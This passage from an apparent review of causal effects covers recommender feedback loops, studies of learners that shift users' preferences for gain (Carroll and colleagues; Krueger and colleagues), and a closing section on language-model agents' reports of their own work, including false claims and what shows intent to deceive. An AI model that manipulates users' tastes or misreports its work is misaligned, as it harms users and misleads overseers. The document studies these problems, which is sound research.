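In the second row, half of the replacements for the first action are the same choice again, which keeps the return at 1, and the other half lead to the luck branch, where the return averages 0.5. Replacing the first action therefore loses 0.25 if it is done before replacing the last action, and nothing if it is done after. Its credit is the average of these losses, 0.125. Replacing the last action loses 0.5 if it is done first and 0.25 if it is done second, so its credit is 0.375. The two credits add up to 0.5, which is how much better this run was than an average one.

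On the luck branch, the last action correctly gets no credit, but the same calculation gives the first action 0.25 after a win and −0.25 after a loss. These values cancel over many runs, so they don't bias learning, though the credit for a single run still includes luck.

With 100 actions, there are far too many combinations to try, so Li and colleagues estimate the credits from random ones. On this task they simulated one alternative for each real run. Wherever the alternative has the same state and action as the real run, it copies the recorded result, and elsewhere it samples a new one at random. They prove that replacing the rewards with these credits doesn't change which policy is best.

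Each method ran 50 times, with up to 3,000 episodes per run. Without added noise, several older methods did as well as the new one or better. The next test added noise with a standard deviation of 3 to every reward. Over 100 steps, this gives the return a standard deviation of about 29, while the best policies on the two branches differ by only 0.45. An agent that compared average returns would need about 16,000 episodes to reduce its standard error to the size of that difference. At this noise level, the new method succeeded more often than all the others, and two standard policy gradient methods failed. The new method used twice as many simulated steps per episode but needed at most a quarter as many episodes.

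The second test required up to 25 correct choices in a row, with a tempting shortcut at every step. Every training run started with one recording of a perfect solution. Only the new method, combined with a way of revisiting important recordings, still worked on chains longer than ten steps. It needed fewer episodes but not less simulation overall, because it simulated 16 alternatives per episode.

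Both tasks are small, and they isolate the difficulties the method addresses. Credit also depends on the comparison policy, much as an action effect depends on the choice of null action. Li and colleagues show this with a 13-step task in which an agent fetches a key, opens a door and walks to a goal. Nearly every step gets similar credit when the comparison policy is random, but the steps after the door get almost none when that policy can already walk to the goal.

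### What each method needs

| Method | What it needs | Where it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Skill and luck split (Pan and Schölkopf) | Trajectories and a learned model of the next state | Transitions missing from the data |
| Hindsight baseline (Mesnard and colleagues) | Trajectories only | The summary reveals the action |
| Repaired target (Yang and colleagues) | Recorded trajectories only | The code reveals the luck |
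| Exact replay (*Look Back*) | A simulator that can repeat its random events | Luck changes which action is best |
| Learned replay (*Look Back*) | A counterfactual model, trained on pairs or ordinary recordings | Errors in the model |
| Shapley credit (Li and colleagues) | A simulator that can continue from any state in a run | Long tasks in which every action matters |

Outside a simulator, the choice is often between a learned replay model and a method that needs only trajectories. The second requires fewer resources, but it relies on a network to remove the right information, and failures are hard to notice. In the number-matching task with little noise, the hindsight method kept running normally but learned less than it should have.

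All these methods also need luck to be independent of the action, given what the learner sees. This holds when an agent learns from its own runs and chooses its actions using only what the learner also sees. It can fail when the agent learns from recordings of someone else. With the robot operator's log, for example, splitting the outcome into skill and luck would attribute some of the wet slope's effect to the skill of the push.

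## Simulated recommender systems

A recommender system learns from the choices people make among the items it shows them, so it can mistake the effect of its own ranking for a preference. Suppose a user values film A at 0.5 and film B at 0.8, but gives less attention to films further down the list. A is listed first and B second, and second place gets 57% as much weight as first. B then counts for 0.8 × 0.57 = 0.46, which is less than A's 0.5, so the user picks A and the system logs a preference for A.

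The example uses the user model from Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt's *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (2017), the founding simulation of this problem, which they call algorithmic confounding. A user's tastes shape both their next choice and their past choices, which determine the recommendations. A platform that ignores its own recommendations can't tell how much of the next choice came from taste.

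The user in the example still prefers B, so only the record is wrong. A recommender can also change what people want, for instance if they grow to like a kind of news because they keep seeing it. Better statistics can correct a biased record of stable tastes. If the tastes have changed, an accurate record will show the new ones, and the question becomes what people would have wanted without the recommender's influence.

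### Do recommenders make users more alike?

Chaney and colleagues simulated 100 users with fixed tastes. Ten new items appeared in each round, and each user picked the unused item with the highest value of

(position in the list)^(−0.8) × value known to the user

On average, users knew 98% of an item's value in advance, and the recommender had access to none of it. Recommendations could therefore do little besides give items a position in the list, and they might help more if users knew less.

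The simulation compared four common recommenders, which ranked items by popularity, by how well their attributes matched the user's profile, by what the user's friends had chosen, or by hidden tastes inferred from everyone's choices (matrix factorization). Of two reference systems, one ranked items at random and the other by their true value to the user.

To measure how alike users became, the researchers paired each user with the one most similar according to the recommender. They scored each pair by dividing the number of items both users had chosen by the number that at least one had chosen. For example, two users who each chose ten items, with five in common, score 5/15 = 0.33. The researchers then compared each pair's score with the same pair's score under the ideal recommender.

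Recommenders trained only once made users slightly too alike, but the effect faded. When the recommenders retrained every round, all four made users more alike than the ideal system did, and the gap kept growing without a matching gain in utility. Users who got less utility also tended to be more like their neighbours. Conformity may have lowered their utility, but unusual tastes could also explain both the lower utility and the similarity.

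It is less clear that the feedback loop was responsible. To isolate its effect, Krauth, Wang and Jordan (2022), in *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference*, trained the same recommender on ratings of either its own recommendations or random items. In their version of Chaney's environment, training on random items made users' recommendations more alike, so feedback seems to have reduced similarity there. In an environment based on real film ratings, feedback increased it. They measured what the system recommended, not what users chose, so the two studies aren't directly comparable. But a comparison with an ideal recommender can't separate the loop's effect from the effects of the algorithm's limitations or the amount of data.

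"Diversity" can also mean different things. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025), in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, simulated online shopping using Amazon data. The feedback loop made each person's purchases more varied but reduced variety across all users. It made users more alike only under some recommenders. Suppose Ann buys three gardening tools and Ben buys three cookbooks. If each replaces two items with the same bestselling lamp and headphones, each basket is more varied, but together they buy four different products instead of six.

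### Tests that favour the old system

Researchers usually test a new recommender by hiding some recorded choices and checking whether it ranks them highly. Suppose a user would enjoy ten popular films and ten obscure ones equally, but the old system showed only the popular ones. All the hidden choices are then popular films, so a new system that suggests popular films scores well and one that suggests the obscure films scores zero. Chaney and colleagues warn that public data sets have this bias. MovieLens, for example, comes from a site whose recommendations rely on similarities between users' ratings, so methods of that type will probably do better on it.

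Jadidinejad, Macdonald and Ounis (2020), in *The Simpson's Paradox in the Offline Evaluation of Recommendation Systems*, compared two methods on MovieLens after dividing the test ratings by how likely the old system was to have shown the item:

| Test ratings | Bayesian personalised ranking | Weighted matrix factorization |
|---|---|---|
| Less exposed items (99% of ratings) | 0.339 | 0.350 |
| Most exposed items (1% of ratings) | 0.695 | 0.418 |
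| All ratings, standard score | 0.373 | 0.369 |

The first method scores higher overall but lower on 99% of the ratings. Jadidinejad and colleagues call this Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within groups reverses when the groups are combined. The paradox usually arises when the things being compared have different mixtures of the groups, but here the ratings are the same for both methods. If we weight the first two rows by their number of ratings, the second method stays ahead, at 0.351 against 0.343. The reversal must come from the standard score, which averages over users and gives extra weight to the top of each list, so a few heavily promoted items can count for much more than 1%.

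The MovieLens data can't show which method users would really prefer, so the researchers used two data sets in which people had also rated randomly chosen songs or coats. They ranked 104 models by a score that weights each group by its size. This ranking matched the one from the random ratings more closely than the standard ranking did, by 14% for songs and 40% for coats.

### Recovering the original ratings

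Sinha, Gleich and Ramani (2017), in *Deconvolving Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, try to undo the recommender's influence using a single snapshot of everyone's ratings. They treat the observed ratings as the sum of the true ratings and those the recommender induced. They acknowledge that separating the two is impossible without strong assumptions, and make these:

- The recommender suggests items similar to those the user has already rated, and the true ratings stay fixed.
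- A single average probability can stand in for users' individual decisions to accept recommendations, and the effect of each further round shrinks by a constant factor.
- Feedback barely changes each user's average rating or the overall size of each item's ratings.
- The recommender's influence is weak enough that the total effect of all rounds stays finite.

The method breaks the table of ratings into patterns, such as a tendency for people who like one action film to like others. If a pattern has a true strength s and α is the strength of the feedback, then

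observed strength = s / (1 − αs²)

With α = 1, feedback raises a strength of 0.5 to 0.67, but a strength of 0.1 only to 0.101. The loop therefore exaggerates the strongest patterns most. Solving the equation for s reverses this:

s = (√(1 + 4α × observed²) − 1) / (2α × observed)

The answer depends on α, which can't be inferred from the snapshot because a population with a true strength of 0.67 and no recommender would produce the same ratings.

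The method worked well on simulated data, where the feedback came from roughly the kind of recommender it assumes. For real data, Sinha and colleagues set α to 1 everywhere and used the result only as a rough indicator. They flagged ratings that departed from a straight-line relationship between the observed and recovered values. These made up 4–5% of ratings on a joke site without a recommender, 27% on Netflix and 28–38% on MovieLens.

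A music experiment provides a closer comparison. The score rose from 11% to 15% when listeners could see how often others had downloaded each song, although neither version had a recommender of the assumed type. The indicator seems to respond to feedback, but also to other things. Beer-review sites scored 15–22%, which surprised the researchers, who suggested that common features such as alcohol content might explain it. This makes it hard to accept their conclusion that Netflix's lower score shows it matched people's tastes better than MovieLens did.

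### Correcting for the recommender's own guesses

A platform can record how likely it was to make each recommendation, so it has more information than a snapshot provides. Krauth and colleagues use these probabilities in a method called causal adjustment for feedback loops. In their causal model, past ratings influence new recommendations only through the system's current estimate of users' tastes. Adjusting for that estimate gives the distribution of ratings under do(recommendation).

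Suppose half of 100 users would give a film 5 stars and the other half 2, so the true average is 3.5. The system has guessed correctly who is who, and shows the film to 40 of the first group and 10 of the second. The recorded average is

(40 × 5 + 10 × 2) / 50 = 4.4

The correction divides each rating's weight by the probability of the recommendation. Ratings from the first group get a weight of 1/0.8 = 1.25, and ratings from the second get a weight of 1/0.2 = 5. Each group then counts as 50 people, and the average is 3.5 again.

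The simplest form of the method requires every possible set of recommendations to have some chance of occurring at every step. Many platforms violate this by never recommending the same item twice. Krauth and colleagues prove that a modified version still works if three other conditions hold. A recommendation must not affect the ratings of other users or items in the same round, its effect must stay the same over time, and each item must have had some chance of being recommended to each user at some point. A system that always shows its top choice would fail the last condition, but recommendations don't have to be purely random. The basic method also can't handle changing tastes, although the researchers suggest extending it with a model of how tastes change.

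In simulations, the correction made predictions more accurate than ordinary retraining did, though training on random items usually did better. In a comparison with 3,000 users and 1,000 items, the average squared error was 2.00 without a correction, 1.90 with the best earlier method and 1.82 with the new one. The correction made recommendations less alike in the environment based on film ratings but more alike in Chaney's environment, where training on random items also made them more alike.

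### Confounding from good engineering

A recommender's owner can in principle record everything that influenced a recommendation, so no confounder needs to be hidden. Merkov, Rohde and colleagues at the advertising company Criteo argue in *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems* (2025) that companies create confounders anyway by ignoring data they have.

One cause is feature engineering, the routine work of choosing which facts about a user a model should consider. Suppose half of a shop's visitors are regulars and half are new, and they click on two adverts at these rates:

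| | Advert A | Advert B |
|---|---|---|
| Regular visitors | 10% | 12% |
| New visitors | 5% | 2% |
| Average | 7.5% | 7% |

A system whose inputs include whether a visitor is a regular shows B to regulars and A to new visitors, except in 10% of cases, when it picks an advert at random. The team then drops that input as not worth the trouble and trains a simpler model on the latest log. In that log, 95% of the people who saw A were new, so A's click rate is 0.95 × 5% + 0.05 × 10% = 5.25%. B's is 11.5% by the same calculation. The simpler model therefore shows B to nearly everyone, although A is better on average.

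If the team trains only on the previous day's data, the error disappears a day later, because the new policy ignores who is a regular. Merkov and colleagues simulated a similar sequence with two features and ten possible recommendations. The click rate fell the day after the team dropped a feature, then recovered the next day.

An A/B test, which gives two versions of a system to different groups of users, can prolong the error. If only one version uses the feature and both learn from a shared log, the version without it stays confounded for as long as the test runs, so the test tends to overstate the feature's value. Separate logs solve this but leave each version with less data.

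Modular design causes a related problem. A company may have one team predict clicks and another predict sales after a click, and multiply the two probabilities. Sales data are scarcer, so the second team has good reason to use fewer features. But the combined system uses both sets of features to choose recommendations, so each team's model leaves out some of the information behind those choices. Merkov and colleagues recommend fitting one model with all the relevant features, then using it to train a simpler policy.

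Their proofs and simulations show convincingly that these practices can cause confounding. The claim that confounding is pervasive is based on how common the practices are, not on measurements of the resulting losses on Criteo's platform or any other.

### How tastes would have moved anyway

All these corrections aim to recover people's tastes or responses from biased records. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues instead study how a recommender changes tastes in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022). They compare the preference shift it induces with a "natural" shift, defined as the change that would occur if the recommender showed random items. Showing random items is their version of a null action, which isn't the same as having no recommender. The comparison also penalises a system that introduces someone to a worthwhile new interest.

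Their method estimates both shifts from past recommendations and choices:

1. A model reads a user's history and estimates the user's current preferences.
2. A formula fixed in advance converts those preferences into predicted choices. Training adjusts the model until its predictions match the recorded choices.
3. To test a new recommender, the model simulates a choice, adds it to the history and repeats.

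The test used simulated users whose preferences were directions on a circle, starting around 130°. With random recommendations, most users drifted towards 80°. A recommender trained to maximise long-term engagement drove them to 270°, where the simulation made users more predictable and therefore easier to engage. A recommender that considered only the next choice had a similar but weaker effect.

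Carroll and colleagues then trained a recommender to value each choice in three ways: by the user's current preferences, by their initial ones and by their natural ones. The table shows the total value over a run:

| Choices valued by | Short-term recommender | Long-term recommender | Long-term, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current preferences | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
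| Natural preferences | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |

The penalty largely prevented the unwanted shift but reduced engagement by about 30%. Results were similar when the recommenders trained on the learned model of the simulated users instead of directly on those users. This matters because a company could hardly let an untested system manipulate real customers.

The estimates were worst for the unpenalised long-term recommender, where a company would need them most. The learned model estimated its value by natural preferences at 2.05, but the true value was −1.09. The model still ranked this recommender below the penalised one, but its estimate left out most of the harm. Estimates also got worse when the formula for choices was wrong, and when the model had to estimate what a particular user's tastes would have been if a different recommender had been used from the start. Predicting the natural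 shift was a fairly easy test, because half of the training data came from a system that showed a balanced selection 80% of the time.

### Learners that gain by changing their users

A recommender can gain accuracy by steering its users, as in performative prediction. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies which training methods lead a learner to do this. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that an algorithm causes in its own input data. For example, a news site might drive away moderate readers or change what the remaining readers want.

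Krueger and colleagues studied when a learner would exploit such a change without being asked to. In one test, a learner predicts two random numbers that average zero, so the best prediction for both is zero. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first becomes perfectly predictable in the next round. This adds about 0.25 to the squared error now, but reduces the total error if the variance it removes later is larger than that. Learners did not do this under ordinary training, but often did under population-based training. This method trains many copies of a learner and regularly replaces the worst with copies of the best, so it favours copies that have made their own later predictions easier.

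A second test was a game in which an agent plays against its own previous action. Defecting always earns 0.5 more than cooperating in the current round but reduces the next round's reward by 1. The agent was supposed to maximize only the current round's reward, and therefore to defect. Population-based training again often led it to cooperate. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the reward of each action, also led it to cooperate in three of five runs.

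In the Q-learning failure, the agent confounds its own data. An agent that rarely switches actions mostly cooperates after cooperating, which earns 0, and defects after defecting, which earns −0.5. Cooperation therefore looks better in its data, although defecting would earn more in any given round.

Another experiment used a toy news recommender. Showing a topic always increased readers' interest in it, and readers used the service more when the top article interested them more. Population-based training improved accuracy faster than ordinary training, but it also changed readers' interests faster and further. At equal accuracy, it changed them more only once accuracy passed 60%.

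One proposed remedy is context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step so that it doesn't benefit from the changes it made. The method largely worked in the two simple tests but not in the news simulation.

### When researchers choose how users respond

Some of these outcomes follow from how the simulations were designed. Chaney's simulated users had fixed tastes, so the simulation couldn't show whether recommenders change them. Krueger's simulation guaranteed that readers' tastes would change, so its only finding was the difference between training methods. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a setting in which manipulation is advantageous, and that real settings may differ.

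A simulation of this kind can show that a mechanism is possible and test a correction against a known truth, but it can't show whether the mechanism exists in real people or how strong it is. Suppose a reader's clicks on political news rise from 20% to 30% in a month. The reader may have become more interested in politics, or the recommender may have found better articles. Simulated readers based on either assumption could match these figures, but the two kinds would respond differently to a new recommender. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) warns that such assumptions may limit how far simulated results apply to real platforms.

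Starting from real ratings makes the initial tastes more realistic, but it doesn't show how people would respond to recommendations they never received. Carroll and colleagues offer a partial check. In their experiments, a wrong formula for how users choose also predicted choices less accurately, and a company could measure that accuracy with real users. But this check can't distinguish between different preferences that lead to the same choices.

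## Measurements on live recommendation platforms

Researchers who study a live platform can see how real people respond to recommendations, but not what the same people would have done without them. For example, a shopper looking at winter gloves on Amazon might click on a recommended hat. If the shopper would have searched for a hat anyway, the visit to the hat's page is part of the world effect, although Amazon records it as coming from the recommendation.

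### Surges in traffic on Amazon

*Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (Sharma, Hofman and Watts, 2015) analyzes the browsing logs of 2.1 million people who had installed a Microsoft toolbar and agreed to share their history. The logs cover nine months from September 2013 and contain 23.4 million visits to Amazon product pages. Each page's web address shows whether the visitor clicked on a recommendation or arrived directly, for example through a search. About 30% of the visits came from recommendations.

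To estimate how many of those visits the recommendations caused, the researchers looked for products with sudden surges in traffic. Suppose a television programme mentions the gloves, and visits to their page rise from 100 to 600 in a day. Clicks from that page to the hat rise from 12 to 27, while direct visits to the hat stay the same. Then

causal click rate = (27 − 12) / (600 − 100) = 3%

The surge is an instrument because it shows the recommendation to more people without giving them another reason to want hats. The steady direct traffic is evidence that demand for hats didn't change. If the recommendation has the same effect on ordinary visitors, it caused 3 of the 12 clicks on the day before the surge, or 25%.

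A surge in visits to a product isn't enough to isolate the effect of its recommendations, because demand for the recommended products may rise at the same time. When the writer George Saunders appeared on television to promote a new book, some viewers probably became interested in his older books too, and might have searched for them without any recommendation. Sharma and colleagues therefore kept only surges during which direct visits to the recommended products changed little compared with the size of the surge. They found 4,774 surges on 4,126 products, and about 90% of the surges passed this test.

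The estimated causal click rate was about 3%. Of every 100 clicks on recommendations, the recommendations caused at most about 25, and the rest would probably have happened anyway. The estimate of 25 is an upper limit because the calculation applies the 3% rate to all ordinary visitors, including those who would have found the recommended product on their own.

The limit holds only if people who arrive in a surge are as easily influenced as ordinary shoppers. Someone who follows a link from a news story to look at one book may be less inclined to browse, so the true share could be above 25%. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate strictly applies only to people who arrive in surges.

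In an earlier randomised trial on a Latin American shopping site, recommendations increased page views per user by 5–9%, which provides a rough check on the Amazon estimate. If recommendations bring in 30% of Amazon's page views and cause a quarter of those, they cause 7.5% of all views, an increase of about 8% over a site without them. The two results are compatible, though the sites differ and the 25% figure covers only one type of recommendation.

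### Splitting visits by how people arrived

Surges are rare, so *Split-door criterion* (Sharma, Hofman and Watts, 2016) introduced a method that can use more of the same data. It accepts any 15-day period in which visits to one product vary independently of direct visits to the product recommended beside it. If cold weather made people want both gloves and hats, for example, visits to the gloves would tend to rise and fall with direct visits to the recommended hat. If the two are unrelated, shared demand probably isn't driving the clicks, and the observed click rate can be treated as the causal one.

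Just over 7,000 of about 114,000 combinations of product pair and period passed the test. These covered more than 5,000 products, compared with about 4,000 for the surge method. The causal click rate was 2.6%, while a simple count over all pairs gave 9.6%. Depending on the product category, 50–80% of the traffic credited to recommendations would have happened without them. A looser test covered nearly 11,000 products, but about a fifth of the accepted cases may have been invalid.

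The method assumes that any hidden demand that leads people to click on a recommendation also leads some people to visit the product directly. It would fail if everyone who wanted a hat relied on the recommendation instead of searching. Sharma and colleagues consider this unlikely because Amazon offers many ways to reach a product and, in theory, a few direct visitors are enough to reveal the demand, but so few visitors may be hard to detect in 15 daily counts.

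The accepted products had nearly the same mix of categories as Amazon's other popular products, but they may still be unusual in other ways. For instance, their recommendations may be less relevant and so get fewer clicks. The close match with the earlier estimate is also weaker support than it seems, because both methods use the same logs and rely on direct visits to measure demand.

### Bots that copy YouTube viewers

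The Amazon estimates concern a single click, but critics of YouTube worry that its recommender leads people towards extreme political videos over many viewings. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024) tested this with automated accounts in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*. For the main experiment, they selected 125 viewing histories from the browsing records of a panel of 87,988 Americans. Thirty-two of the histories were centrist and 93 contained a lot of far-right content.

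For each history, four bots watched the same 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same information about all of them. They then watched 60 more videos, each following a different rule:

- The control bot continued with the videos that the real person had watched.
- Another bot always chose the top recommendation in the sidebar.
- Another chose at random from the sidebar.
- The last chose at random from the homepage.

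The bots that relied on recommendations watched less partisan content, on average, than the control bot. The difference was small for centrist histories and largest for the heaviest far-right viewers. The difference didn't change systematically over the 60 videos, so there was no sign that recommendations gradually led the bots to more extreme content. This is good evidence that people with these viewing histories would watch more moderate content by following only YouTube's recommendations than by making their own choices, at least since the company changed its algorithm in 2019.

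A second experiment measured how quickly the recommender adapts when a user's behaviour changes. Bots watched 30 or 120 videos from a far-right history and then switched to a centrist one. After roughly 30 centrist videos, the sidebar showed what a centrist viewer would see, regardless of the earlier history's length. The homepage adapted more slowly and still showed a few far-right videos after 90 centrist ones.

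Bots have no tastes, so they can't show how recommendations change a person's tastes. Suppose a moderate viewer tries a recommended partisan channel, enjoys it, and a year later searches for it every day. The control bot would reproduce those searches, and the study would count them as the viewer's own preference although a recommendation started the habit. A bot that follows recommendations would watch the same channel without becoming more likely to look for it again. To measure such a preference shift, researchers would need to rerun the same user with different recommendations, which is possible only in simulation.

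The experiment therefore measured what the recommender offers to someone whose tastes are already formed. It also compressed months of viewing into two or three days and used only desktop histories. Hosseinmardi and colleagues don't think the faster viewing changed YouTube's response much, but they can't rule out that it did.

### What personalisation is worth to Netflix

Netflix recommends titles that it expects each user to like, so the people who see a recommendation were already more likely to watch the title. Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, try to separate these two influences. Five of the six researchers worked at Netflix, and the sixth was a paid contractor. Their model gives each title a score for each user on each day:

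score = match with the user's tastes + bonus if recommended + random noise

The user watches the title with the highest score, or nothing if no title scores high enough. The model estimates tastes from what the user has watched. Estimating the bonus requires comparing similar users who received different recommendations for reasons unrelated to their tastes. Netflix creates some of this variation because its system includes random exploration in order to learn. The model accounts for the information the system had about each user and treats the remaining variation as random. It was fitted to 35 days of viewing by two million American users in early 2025.

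The researchers then checked the model with a randomised experiment. For five weeks, each of eight groups of about a million users saw more titles from one category, such as films or unscripted shows, and fewer from others. They measured where the lost views went. If the demoted titles lose 100 views and a comedy gains 20, the comedy's diversion ratio is 0.2. The model's predicted ratios had a correlation of 0.86 with the measured ones and explained 73% of their variation.

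This is strong support for the model's predictions about small changes in recommendations. The main results, however, come from simulations that replace the whole recommender, which nobody in the experiment experienced:

| Replacement for the current system | Change in viewing | Change in concentration on a few titles |
|---|---|---|
| Random titles | −16% | −2.5% |
| The most popular titles for everyone | −12% | +42.5% |
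| Matrix factorization | −4% | +37.5% |

Viewing here means the chance that a user watches something on a given day. Matrix factorization is the kind of method Netflix used about ten years earlier. The researchers simulated a basic, untuned version, so the 4% may overstate the progress since then. But users might also trust recommendations less if the recommendations got worse, and the model doesn't include this effect, which could make the 4% too low.

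The 16% doesn't mean that recommendations cause only 16% of the views of the titles they promote. A user who doesn't see one title recommended may watch another, so total viewing changes less than the viewing of each title. To study single titles, the researchers compared users who received a recommendation with average users who didn't. They split the difference in the chance of watching into three parts:

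- **Selection (51.3%).** The chosen users were more likely to watch the title anyway.
- **Exposure (6.8%).** A recommendation makes even an average user more likely to watch it.
- **Targeting (41.9%).** The recommendation has a larger effect on the chosen users than on average ones.

Suppose 1 in 1,000 average users would watch a title without a recommendation and 3 in 1,000 would watch it with one, in line with the model's estimate that exposure triples the chance. Exposure then adds 2 views per 1,000 users. If these 2 views are 6.8% of the difference between average users without the recommendation and chosen users with it, selection adds about 15 views and targeting about 12. Among 1,000 chosen users, about 16 would watch the title without the recommendation and 30 with it. A little over half of the views would therefore have happened anyway, compared with at least three quarters of the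 clicks in the 2015 Amazon study.

The split between exposure and targeting depends partly on the model's formula. Each title has the same bonus for every user, but the formula makes that bonus raise the chance more for users who already like the title. A bonus that raises one user's chance from 0.1% to 0.3% would raise a more interested user's chance from 1% to 2.9%. The model leaves out other reasons why some users may respond more strongly to recommendations.

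Zielnicki and colleagues make no precise claims about whether personalisation benefits users. Their model lets tastes change as people watch more, but they don't try to separate titles that changed a viewer's tastes from titles that revealed them.

### A campaign that changed what the recommender learned

A temporary change in recommendations can have lasting effects if the system learns from users' responses. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studied a campaign on one of China's largest short-video platforms. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short clips telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. From 29 April to 6 May 2022, the platform raised these clips in the ranking between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random 10% of users. The boost stopped for each user once one clip had appeared in their feed.

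The researchers compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. About 18% of the campaign group received a clip, compared with 2% of the control group. The campaign had the opposite of its intended effect. Night-time use was 14.75% higher in the campaign group that week, and total use was 2.18% higher. After the campaign ended, total use stayed almost 1% higher for six weeks. Night-time use was still 3.6% higher after eight weeks.

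Luo and colleagues think the recommender had underestimated some users' interest in celebrity content. Because it rarely showed them such videos, it collected little evidence that could correct the mistake. The campaign supplied that evidence, much as small random corrections reveal how a drone responds to its motors. But the clips might also have changed the users, for example by advertising celebrity videos to them. To separate these explanations, the researchers split viewing into two factors:

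videos watched = videos recommended × share of recommended videos watched

The number of videos recommended measures what the algorithm did, and the share watched measures how users responded. The researchers also measured how closely each of 38 categories was linked to celebrity entertainment in people's feeds before the campaign. Recommendations increased most in the closely linked categories (p < 0.001). Users watched a larger share of the recommended videos in almost every category, but the size of this increase was not clearly related to how closely the category was linked to celebrity entertainment (p = 0.23). If the clips had worked as celebrity advertising, the share watched should have increased most in the closely linked categories. The researchers think the algorithm more likely became better at choosing videos within each category.

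The clips could also have made people like the whole platform more. If so, they would probably have watched more live streams too, which the short-video recommender doesn't control. Live viewing didn't change, but Luo and colleagues can't completely rule out an advertising effect.

The experiment shows convincingly that recommendations changed and that the campaign's effects outlasted it. It is less clear that the algorithm's learning started the change, because a recommender also responds to what its users do. If the clips had given people a taste for late-night entertainment, their behaviour would have shifted the recommendations in the same direction. The share of recommendations for celebrity entertainment rose by only 1.5% during the campaign and 0.6% afterwards, while the share for games rose by 3.9% in both periods. This is odd if the system mainly learned that people wanted celebrities.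 The researchers also point to larger effects among users who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content, but those differences weren't statistically significant.

A direct test would be to show the campaign to two random groups and include only one group's responses in the training data. If night-time use stayed higher only in that group, the algorithm's learning would be the likely cause.

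The effect is also large. If the clips account for the whole difference between the groups, they nearly doubled night-time use among people who saw a clip because of the boost. The recommender learns from all its users, so the campaign may have changed the control group's recommendations too. Luo and colleagues therefore treat their estimates as lower limits, since the true effect could be larger.

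### Natural and randomised experiments compared

| Study | Short-run clicks or viewing | Lasting changes in taste | Effects on later training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon (Sharma and colleagues) | Yes, for page visits | No | No |
| YouTube (Hosseinmardi and colleagues) | Only for bots that follow fixed rules | No | Partly, through how recommendations adapt to an account |
| Netflix (Zielnicki and colleagues) | Yes | Not separated from existing tastes | No |
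| Sleep campaign (Luo and colleagues) | Yes | Possibly, but mixed with the algorithm's learning | Probably, but mixed with changes in taste |

A natural experiment, such as a surge in traffic, lets outsiders study a platform without its cooperation. But they can't choose who is affected, and they must assume that nothing else links the surge to the clicks. Random assignment removes the need for that assumption, but usually only the platform can arrange it. The Netflix study combines the two approaches, using incidental variation to fit a detailed model and a randomised experiment to check it.

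Short experiments can also miss later effects. If Luo and colleagues had stopped measuring when the campaign ended, they would have missed the eight weeks of higher night-time use that followed. Experiments also tend to test small changes, so they provide little evidence about performative power, the largest change a platform could cause.

To measure lasting changes in taste, a platform could give random groups different recommendations for several months and then switch everyone to the same ones, which none of these studies did. After the switch, the recommender would have to ignore what people watched during those months, or the groups would keep seeing different videos. If the groups still searched for different things long afterward, the earlier recommendations would probably have changed what people wanted.

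## Tests of what language-model agents report about their own work

A platform's log doesn't show what its users would have done without recommendations, but the log of a language-model agent does show what the agent did. Such an agent is a language model that works through a task with tools, for example by opening files and running commands, and then reports to the user. Suppose a company asks one to make its website faster. The report may make three kinds of claim:

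| Kind of claim | Example | What it takes to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Action | "I tested all 40 pages" | The log of the agent's actions |
| Success | "The pages now load in under a second" | A measurement of the result |
| Impact | "My changes halved the loading time" | An estimate of the loading time without the changes |

If the company switched to faster servers on the same day, the claims about action and success may be true while the claim about impact is false.

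An agent may make a false claim because it lost track of which pages it tested. To show that it intended to deceive, a researcher needs evidence that it had the correct information when it wrote the report, and that it made the false claim in order to mislead. A mismatch between the report and the log doesn't show either.

### Recognising one's own text

To report on its work, an agent has to tell its own actions from everything else in its context. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, tested a basic form of this ability by checking whether a language model reacts differently to text it wrote itself. They compared base models, trained only to predict existing text, with post-trained models, which are also trained to answer as an assistant.

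Their measure is the entropy of the model's prediction for the next token, a word or part of a word:

entropy = −Σ p log p

where p is the probability of each possible token. A model that hesitates between two equally likely tokens has an entropy of 0.69 nats. If it gives one of them 99%, the entropy is 0.06.

Post-trained models had 3 to 4 times lower entropy when continuing their own text than other text. Base models lacked this gap. In the most careful comparison, five post-trained models answered the same 20 prompts, and each then read all the answers. Every model had its lowest entropy on its own answers. If one model wrote more predictable text than the others, all five should have had their lowest entropy on that model's answers.

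In the comparisons between models' answers, the gap depended on model size. It was near zero for models with about 2 billion parameters and 0.1 to 0.4 nats for those with about 70 billion, although the paper's summary describes the three- to fourfold difference as holding across size classes.

In one model family with public copies from each stage of training, the effect first appeared after training on example answers, and only for text in the assistant's part of a conversation. Training on preferences between answers extended it to other text. This is surprising because neither stage requires the model to practise on its own output. Asvin G. and Lindsey suggest that post-training makes a model more confident when it writes as the assistant, and that the resulting run of unsurprising tokens makes it more confident still. They found an internal signal that tracks how surprising the latest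 token was, and artificially raising this signal raised the entropy.

A model can recognise its own text in this way without knowing the effects of its actions. If an agent restarts a server and the website comes back, the model may recognise the restart command as its own but still be unable to tell whether the website would have recovered anyway. Similarly, an animal needs a model of what its motor command does, as well as a copy of the command, to identify its own effects. Surprise is also an unreliable sign of authorship, because a memorised poem is as unsurprising as the model's own words. Lower entropy doesn't show that the model handles its own words correctly, because a model that takes its own guess as evidence also becomes more confident.

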